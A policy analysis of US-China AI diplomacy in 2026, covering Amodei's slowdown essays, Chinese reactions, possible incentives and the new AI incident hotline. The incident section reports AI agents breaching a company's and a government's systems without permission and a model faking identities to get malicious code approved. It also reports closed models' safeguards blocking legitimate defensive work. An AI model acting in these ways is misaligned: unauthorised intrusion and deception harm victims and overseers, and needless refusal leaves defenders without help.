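Amodei attached conditions to the third step. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes his request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted action against smuggling and against the use of data centres outside China. Two months later, the Commerce Department's rule on remote access did some of what he had asked for.

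The length of the slowdown helps explain these conditions. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. By most estimates, Chinese models trail American ones by well under a year, so American companies could not slow down for that long and stay ahead unless China slowed down too or the gap grew. Amodei asked for both, but trying to widen the gap makes it harder to get China to agree to slow down.

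Other company heads agreed quickly. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as supporters. Two days before the essay appeared, Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, had argued against slowing down. In his reply, reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Altman agrees on the need to pace and promises that OpenAI will also let in independent evaluators, but he does not mention China or chips. The executives' support is therefore good evidence that they would accept more scrutiny, but much weaker evidence that they agree on terms for Beijing.

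Western critics attacked the essay from opposite directions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that an unregulated race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public. A leading company benefits from rules that keep its competitors behind it. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with Trump that winning is what matters.

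In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions the premise that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds that Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it. A few months' lead on one kind of model need not outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. This is a serious objection to the conditions, which are worth offending Beijing over only if a Chinese lead would be about as dangerous as Amodei believes.

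### The November sequel

The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), appeared on November 30 and sets out principles for an American law, including compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Under this limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to make future models more capable. China gets less attention, but Amodei still wants Washington to coordinate with Beijing on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and welcomes the incident channel that the two governments agreed on after the first essay.

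The sequel also calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", although Anthropic had asked in June for a way to pause. A company can want the ability to pause without wanting to use it, but a Chinese official reading both texts could fairly wonder when Anthropic would use it.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports most of the legal principles but thinks the plan is far too small. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated how much each measure would delay AI that can fully automate AI research, or other dangerous abilities:

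| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| A waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every new model | About 2 months |
| The 14-day waiting period that Anthropic is trying, if it continued throughout | About 2 weeks |
| Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next large training run | 2 to 3 days |

The postponement does so little because the company continues its research in the meantime. The estimates are very uncertain, and the first rests on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements.

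Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He therefore thinks the United States should pause AI research first, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. Lifland suggests the draft by Scher and colleagues as one of two models for the deal. If China were determined to race anyway, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

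How much an accord matters depends on which of them is right about the time needed. Congress could impose a 60-day delay without asking China for anything, because it fits inside the present gap, but a delay of several years does not fit. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job properly. The case that a short delay might be enough depends largely on that assertion.

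Pausing first would also be a gamble, because American companies would lose part of their lead before China had promised anything, though that sacrifice would make the pause a believable signal.

### What Beijing rejected

Asked about Amodei's September essay two days after it appeared, Guo Jiakun of the Chinese foreign ministry called for cooperation on AI and warned that fearmongering and confrontation would only set back efforts to govern it globally, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Guo neither accepted nor refused a slower pace. "Fearmongering" could refer to Amodei's warnings about AI or to his warnings about China, and which one Guo meant matters for an accord.

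The state-run *Global Times* was clearer. Its editorial objected to the terms of the essay, which it said seemed on the surface to be about global security but was "packed with containment provisions targeting China". On September 16 the same paper published Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, in which Chinese experts said that Americans who opposed any slowdown also wanted to contain China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had just said that the United States could not stop AI development without losing its edge to China. The experts thought he and Amodei differed only on how to contain China. They called for more coordination between major economies and for open, inclusive governance.

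A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai looks for the commercial interests and political considerations behind an earlier Anthropic essay from June. The commentary resembles Karpf's criticism and shows that distrust of the messenger isn't limited to the Chinese government.

| Part of Amodei's plan | Chinese response |
|---|---|
| AI carries serious risks that need managing | Officials agree, though the foreign ministry objects to fearmongering |
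| Governments should cooperate on those risks | Agreed |
| Developers should slow down | No clear answer |
| The United States should keep its lead | Rejected as containment |
| Chip controls should stay | Rejected |

There are two plausible explanations for why Guo's reply did not address slowing down. Beijing may have seen no need to discuss it when the proposed terms were so easy to attack. Or it may not want to slow down on any terms and may have welcomed the excuse to avoid the subject. The safety framework that China's standards committee published the same day slightly supports the second explanation, because it describes the speed of AI development as a concern but still puts innovation first.

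Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation would look like if Washington wanted China's help with safety while restricting its access to computing power. The obvious test would be to propose that both countries slow down, with the chip controls open to negotiation, but nobody has put this to Beijing. Until an American government does, the Chinese reaction to Amodei is strong evidence of how China views his terms but poor evidence of how it views slowing down.

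### Rewards, penalties and the worked example

In the higher-risk version of the earlier worked example, China needs to be 75% sure of American restraint before it holds back. A reward or penalty has to lower that threshold. If China receives a reward worth 1 when both sides hold back, then holding back is worth 7p − 4(1 − p), where p is China's confidence in American restraint. Racing is still worth 6p − 1, so the required confidence falls to 60%. A penalty worth 1 for racing while the other side holds back has the same effect.

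A penalty that China suffers whatever it does has no effect on its choice, because the penalty lowers all the payoffs equally and leaves the figure at 75%. For the same reason, chip controls that will stay in place whether or not China cooperates may slow it down, but they give it no reason to sign. In the lower-risk version, restraint would make sense only if a reward or penalty were worth more than 2.

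### What Washington could offer

**Chip access** is the most valuable concession the United States can offer, and the most dangerous. The January 2026 rule lets Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as American customers do, which could be as many as two million, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips implies that China had computing power equal to about two million H100s at the end of 2025, so those sales could roughly double it.

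Tarun Chhabra, who led the American delegation at the Geneva talks and later joined Anthropic, argued in Senate testimony that chips and the tools to make them are the most important factor under American control. Chhabra (2025) feared that access to them could let China close the gap. Anthropic makes the same case in its scenarios for 2028, calling computing power the most important ingredient of frontier AI. If they are right, selling China chips in exchange for a limit on training would strengthen China before anyone knew whether it would keep to the limit. Delivering the chips in stages, each after China passed a compliance check, would reduce that risk.

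The more awkward problem is that China may not want the chips enough. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testified that no H200 sales had been completed and that Chinese policy was an obstacle, according to a commentary in The Washington Times. The Carnegie Endowment predicted in December 2025 that Beijing would make customers keep using Huawei's products and let foreign chips fill the gaps.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, describes a choice for Washington between trading away its export controls and enforcing them firmly, but considers a middle path more likely. That path may be the worst of the three for an accord, because leaky controls do little to hold China back and it is hard to promise to lift controls that might change at any time.

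**Shared benefits** sound attractive but are hard to specify. China already has good models and gives many of them away. Access to the best closed American models, for medicine or science, would be a real gain, but it would also give Chinese developers more outputs to distil. It would reverse current practice too. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies anywhere in the world with majority Chinese owners from its services. Computing time for poorer countries would be safer, but Beijing would gain little from it directly.

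Letting China help draft the accord would require the United States to give up almost no technology. The experts in the *Global Times* also asked for inclusive governance. Chinese negotiators would probably try to use their seat to weaken inspections, as they did over the test ban, but a text written without them would give Beijing a good reason to refuse even reasonable inspections. A seat is not enough by itself, since the export-credit talks failed even though China had helped to set them up.

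Later deadlines for Chinese companies respond most directly to China's complaint. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Under a common ceiling near the level of today's best American models, American companies could stop at once while Chinese companies had a year to catch up. One year might be enough, compared with ten in the Montreal Protocol, because Chinese models are already close to that level.

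American politicians would correctly see this as handing over the lead. Several more companies would also have models at the ceiling, some with published weights, so the ceiling would have to be low enough for that to be tolerable. A president who believed that whoever wins AI wins everything could not agree to it, but one who thought the lead would vanish anyway might, because the United States would at least get a limit in exchange.

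### What Washington could threaten

Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle China to get a mutual deal. The structure is right, because the United States can drop the threat when China signs. Its promise to lift restrictions would be more credible if Washington said in advance which ones it would lift and what China had to do first. Chinese negotiators would still have reason to doubt it, because the rules on the H20 changed so often.

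Wider trade measures, such as tariffs, would reach parts of the Chinese economy that chip controls do not. But according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, China depends less on the American market than it did in Trump's first term and has shown that it can withhold critical minerals and magnets. This affected American factories in 2025. By threatening tariffs over AI, Washington would also risk the current trade truce for a promise about training runs that it could not yet verify.

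Under exclusion, members of an accord would deny outsiders chips, markets or safety information. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions are a precedent. Members could refuse to let outsiders' models run in their data centres or on government computers, but they could not easily stop people from downloading open-weight models. Withholding warnings about dangerous incidents would endanger members too.

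China is also too large to isolate in this way. It makes its own chips, and its AI cooperation organisation has 38 founding members that would be reluctant to choose sides. Exclusion would put far more pressure on countries such as Indonesia and Brazil, which need foreign chips and models, than on China.

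## The Trump-Xi meetings of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before December 6. In September their governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a direct line for AI incidents, and both published these commitments. In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a further agreement to keep humans involved in major military decisions, but the Chinese accounts of that meeting do not mention it. None of these agreements limits the AI models that companies in either country may train.

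### Beijing in May

Trump's visit to China in May was the first by an American president since 2017. The presidents agreed to build a constructive relationship of "strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), and Trump invited Xi to Washington for the autumn. In arms control, the phrase usually means that neither side has a reason to strike first, but here it covers the whole relationship, including trade.

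The meetings achieved less on AI. The two sides discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that nobody signed anything on AI guardrails in Beijing, and that the chips Washington had licensed for China were still not being shipped four months later.

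### New York and Washington in September

Bessent met He Lifeng, the vice-premier who runs China's economic diplomacy, in New York on September 20, three days before Xi arrived for a state visit. Bessent told reporters that the two countries had established an AI dialogue and that Washington had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. On September 24 China's commerce ministry said the countries had held their first dialogue on AI, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. The ministry did not count the talks that officials had held in Geneva in 2024.

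Economic officials led these talks, whereas diplomats and security officials had led the ones in Geneva. Bessent and He are more senior than their predecessors and closer to their presidents, which makes a deal easier to reach. But they also handle tariffs, so a trade dispute could easily interrupt the AI talks.

The two governments published separate texts instead of a joint one. The White House released the American version late on September 25 in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released the Chinese version a day later, as the seventh of eight points in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two side by side.

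| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The direct line | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

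*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides agreed to call the technology "super intelligence." The Chinese text does not use the term. The difference is harmless as long as everyone knows that the Trump administration means AI in general. But most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than humans, so a later official could argue that an "SI incident" must involve such a system, and that an ordinary agent breaking into a server does not count.

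The dates differ too. An October session would have met the American deadline but not the Chinese one, while a session on November 20 would have fitted the Chinese text but, on a strict reading, missed the American deadline. The difference was probably careless drafting, but in a treaty the two governments would have had to agree on one word.

The two governments disagree more seriously about what the new relationship requires, having agreed on a phrase but not on what it meant. The Chinese text bases the relationship on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Foreign Minister Wang Yi, explaining these terms to reporters after the visit, said that fairness includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). By that definition, the American policy of keeping a lead in AI is unfair.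 Bessent said in November that American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The Chinese text lists the memorandum separately from the AI line and does not specify which one officials should use if an AI system caused trouble in a military network.

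### What is undecided about the incident channel

The published texts do not define an incident, name the agencies that would staff the line, or describe what either side must do after an alert. The day after the announcement, Berkowitz noted that nobody knew which incidents would be serious enough for an alert or what each side would tell the other.

Bessent's original proposal covered incidents that could threaten national security. That condition is missing from the published texts, and several cases from 2026 show how much depends on it:

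- The July attack on Hugging Face involved a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents. The victim was a private company outside China, so Washington might not have considered it a threat to Chinese security. Chinese companies would still have wanted to know about it, because the same agents could have reached their servers.
- In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without permission. This affected a government's systems, but not those of either party to the agreement.
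- An Anthropic model created false identities and contacted real people to get them to approve malicious code. The attempt did not need to succeed to be a useful warning.
- American agencies accuse Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with Beijing's knowledge. Washington treats this as a security matter, but China calls the accusation "groundless". If distillation counted as an incident, officials would soon be using the line to exchange complaints.

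A narrow definition of a reportable incident would keep the channel free for emergencies but exclude most of the cases from which the two countries could learn. A broad definition would produce so many reports that an urgent one might get lost. The governments could avoid both problems by reporting emergencies by telephone and sending a written summary of lesser incidents every few months.

Governments also cannot report incidents they do not know about. Australian officials learned of the June breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A direct line between Washington and Beijing would have the same weakness if the developer did not tell its own government promptly. Lim and Kok identify private-sector involvement as a missing element. The companies seem willing to take part. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the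 UN Security Council on September 23 for fast, shared incident reporting, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a global alert system, though only after smaller agreements and ways to verify them.

Several agencies on each side could staff the line. The US Treasury negotiated it, but the cyber-defence agency CISA and the model-testing centre CAISI know more about the subject. China's internet regulator, CAC, has the technical staff, while the foreign ministry usually handles messages from other governments. A technical team could exchange details of an attack within minutes. A diplomat would probably have to ask for instructions first, but could speak for the government if the incident began to look like an act of war.

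Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that named contacts, emergency procedures and a system for classifying incidents would help the two sides establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. Sun thinks the mechanism can start without strategic trust, as long as both countries accept that they are vulnerable. They can set up the line on that basis, but the side that receives an alert still has to decide whether to believe it.

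Suppose Chinese engineers find an American AI agent in a power grid's control network and think an accident and an attack are equally likely. An American official then calls to say it was an accident. If Washington would make this call in 80% of real accidents, but also in 40% of attacks as a cover story, the call should raise China's estimate that it was an accident from 50% to 67%. Now suppose the official also provides the agent's accounts and server addresses so that the Chinese can shut it down. An attacker would rarely do that. If Washington would do so in 80% of real accidents but only 5% of attacks, the estimate should rise to 94%. These figures are illustrative.

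An alert is therefore much more useful if it helps the other side stop the damage. Such an alert is also riskier to send, because the details would show a rival how the developer runs its agents and perhaps which software flaw the agent exploited. American security agencies may object to giving Chinese hackers that information, and Chinese agencies would have the same objection to giving it to American hackers.

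Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his team tried to use closed American models to defend itself in July, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so it used an open Chinese model instead. The two governments could do more to help each other after an alert by agreeing in advance on which tools each would make available to the other's defenders. The September texts include no such agreement.

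### Earlier hotlines

Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", according to Berkowitz. Washington and Moscow set up that link, which was actually a teleprinter, in 1963 and used it during the Middle East war of 1967. Washington and Beijing agreed on a direct line for their presidents in 1998 and one for their defence ministries in 2008, but in several crises China did not answer calls from Washington, whether or not they were made on a special line.

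| Crisis | What happened when the Americans called |
|---|---|
| American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade, May 1999 | President Jiang Zemin did not speak to President Clinton for about a week |
| Collision of an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter, April 2001 | Calls from the American embassy went unanswered for hours |
| Chinese fear of an American attack, October 2020 | General Mark Milley reached his Chinese counterpart and reassured him |
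| Chinese balloon over the United States, February 2023 | China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart |

Lim and Kok cite the Belgrade case and doubt that the new system would improve on this record. Belgrade is the most worrying precedent because an accidental AI attack could look very similar. The United States had done the damage and wanted to explain that it was a mistake. The equipment worked, but the Chinese leadership was angry and unwilling to listen. In 2023 the Chinese defence ministry said that by shooting down the balloon, Washington had failed to create a proper atmosphere for dialogue, so Beijing was refusing to talk in protest.

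The 2020 call went better. Milley offered reassurance that the Chinese military wanted, neither country had just suffered a public humiliation, and the two generals could talk without their presidents first settling a dispute. An AI incident might resemble this call more than Belgrade if the agent were spreading through both countries' networks, because each side would need information from the other. If the victims were all Chinese and the developer was American, Belgrade would be the closer comparison.

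A less familiar precedent, but one closer in subject, is the 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi not to support the theft of trade secrets by hacking. They also created a dialogue between senior officials, with a hotline for cases that had stalled. Officials met several times, but the arrangement lapsed during Trump's first term. It depended on the political interest of the countries' leaders, as the new AI dialogue does.

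Regular use would reduce both problems, and it is easier to arrange between technical teams than between presidents. Staff who exchanged a test message every week and minor incident reports every month would know each other and would not need a political decision before calling.

### Shenzhen in November

The presidents met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, where Xi was hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely on AI's risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for U.S.-China relations.

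Bessent described a more specific result on CNBC the next day, calling the military pledge one of the trip's main achievements. AsiaOne quoted him describing the pledge in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and no "major military operation" should be launched without a human being involved.

These would be quite different promises. Warships in both navies carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a human would be too slow. A rule about "any" military decision would forbid that, while a rule about major actions probably would not. The third version is the weakest because it would let software choose every target in an offensive, as long as a human was involved in launching it.

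The Chinese accounts do not confirm any of the three. The Xinhua report on the government's website does not mention military decisions, and neither does the longer version in Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi's remark about human control is compatible with the pledge, but it was a general appeal that did not refer to armed forces.

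The omission does not prove that Bessent was wrong, because a short diplomatic summary can leave things out. But both reports mention the agreement to draw up an action plan, and a pledge to keep humans in control would have fitted Xi's public position, so Beijing had good reason to announce the pledge if it considered it a formal commitment. The most likely explanation is that the presidents agreed on the idea in conversation and Bessent presented it as an agreement. The nuclear statement of 2024 is better established because both governments published it.

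The two Chinese reports also translate Xi's words differently. The government's website uses "safety risks" where Guangming Online uses "security risks", presumably for the same Chinese word, *anquan*, which can mean either. Guangming Online reports that Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence", so Chinese state media will use the American term when reporting his words.

It is unclear whether officials held the separate exchange promised for November. Neither the Chinese reports from Shenzhen nor AsiaOne's account of Bessent's interview mentions a session of the dialogue. Either government would be interpreting the promise generously if it claimed that the presidents' own discussion of AI in November fulfilled it, because presidents with trade, Taiwan and drugs to discuss could hardly have worked out how to classify an AI incident. In 2024 both governments published accounts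 of the Geneva talks soon after they ended. A similar account, with a date and the names of the delegations, would show that the exchange took place.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also met together in Shenzhen. They reached agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026).

### Trump and his officials

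While Bessent negotiated the AI dialogue, Trump publicly argued against restrictions on AI. He had dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. On September 22, two days after the New York talks, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

On the morning of September 24, hours before receiving Xi at the White House, Trump posted that super intelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He said China held the same position and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. His government announced the new dialogue and incident channel the next day. Prosecutors can punish an American company after an accident, but they have no authority over a developer in Beijing, a gap that an international channel would help to fill.

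Trump was only partly right about China. Standing beside him later that day, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to manage AI and keep it under human control, which goes further than leaving it where it is. But Beijing had just attacked Amodei's proposal for a slowdown, so the two presidents agreed in opposing it.

Trump's position softened slightly but inconsistently that autumn. By early October he had announced a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on November 19, the day he met Xi, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according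 to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). In the same speech he accepted that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management.

Most of these statements are compatible. An incident channel does not regulate any company, so a president can oppose regulation and still want a channel to Beijing. The post of September 24 is harder to explain, because a new dialogue and a new channel change the existing arrangements. Chinese negotiators could reasonably wonder whether Bessent spoke for the president. Clayton's task force gives them another reason to ask who in Washington is responsible.

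Trump's opposition to regulation also limits what the channel can do. Without rules requiring American companies to report incidents promptly, the US government would depend on them to volunteer the information it had promised to pass on.

### Chinese words and conduct

Chinese statements were more consistent in tone but also conflicted with the government's actions. During the September visit, Xi said that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate, according to Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). Wang Yi reported that the presidents thought the countries should use their respective strengths rather than "guard against each other". But China was already taking ordinary precautions against the United States as a rival. Less than two weeks earlier, its minister of state security had warned that American models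 could threaten China's critical infrastructure, and Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from relying on American chips.

Xi's phrase about human control commits him to very little. He had used almost the same words in July, so he was probably repeating his own position. Roytburg suggests instead that the phrase echoed what speakers had told the Security Council the day before.

Trump and Chinese state media also each thought that warnings of catastrophe served to slow their own country down and help the other. Neither suspicion is absurd, since the terms of a limit could favour either country. But both governments apparently found it easier to question the motives behind the warnings than to discuss the danger itself.

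In September, China asked for relief from the chip controls, and Roytburg describes this as one of Xi's main requests. None of the eight published points grants this relief, but Beijing accepted the dialogue and the channel.

### A first step or very little?

Analysts who welcomed the September agreement mostly valued it as a start. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that the New York meeting was a success because both sides had committed to keep talking. He expected substantive progress only after trust had grown, and thought later meetings could take up distillation and AI weapons. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough in the summit but thought its working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

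Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, considered the notification system an achievable way to build confidence but questioned whether the two sides would use it effectively. He expected that "little will change" in the competition because companies in both countries would keep pressing for an advantage.

Much of the press coverage was more critical. ABC News' *Trump-Xi takeaways* (2026) observed that Trump was not sharing any victories he might have won in September, and that many Republicans had expected him to pressure Xi. After the Shenzhen meeting, Ordoñez's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found that Trump's press conference on November 20 offered little beyond a joint statement of unity on some issues. That same day, Bessent described the military pledge as a major achievement.

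Chen's case depends on what happens next, and it is weaker in December than in September. A first meeting can reasonably end with a promise of a second. By December the presidents had met again, but neither the Chinese reports nor Bessent's account from Shenzhen includes any progress on the channel. Officials may be working on it quietly, since governments often keep crisis procedures confidential, but they would have to tell AI companies how to report an incident, which would be difficult to keep secret.

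Harjani's doubts are better supported, although the agreement is still an improvement on the previous year. When Trump took office in January 2025, his team showed little interest in continuing the Biden-era talks. Twenty months later, both governments had promised in writing to hold a dialogue. That commitment makes it easier for an official on either side to ask for a meeting after the next serious accident.

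### The G20 summit in Miami

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. In September each government promised to support the other's summit, and both presidents said they intended to attend. According to AsiaOne, the two leaders will probably have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each side and the future of the trade truce. AsiaOne does not list AI among these issues, though the action plan agreed in Shenzhen could include it.

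In Miami, the presidents could make the September agreement more useful without addressing chips or training limits. They could name the agencies responsible for the channel, publish a working definition of an incident and set a date for the next session of the dialogue. Xi could also confirm the military pledge, ideally in the same words as Trump. But the trade truce expires on January 10, less than a month after the summit, and both presidents are likely to spend most of their time on it.
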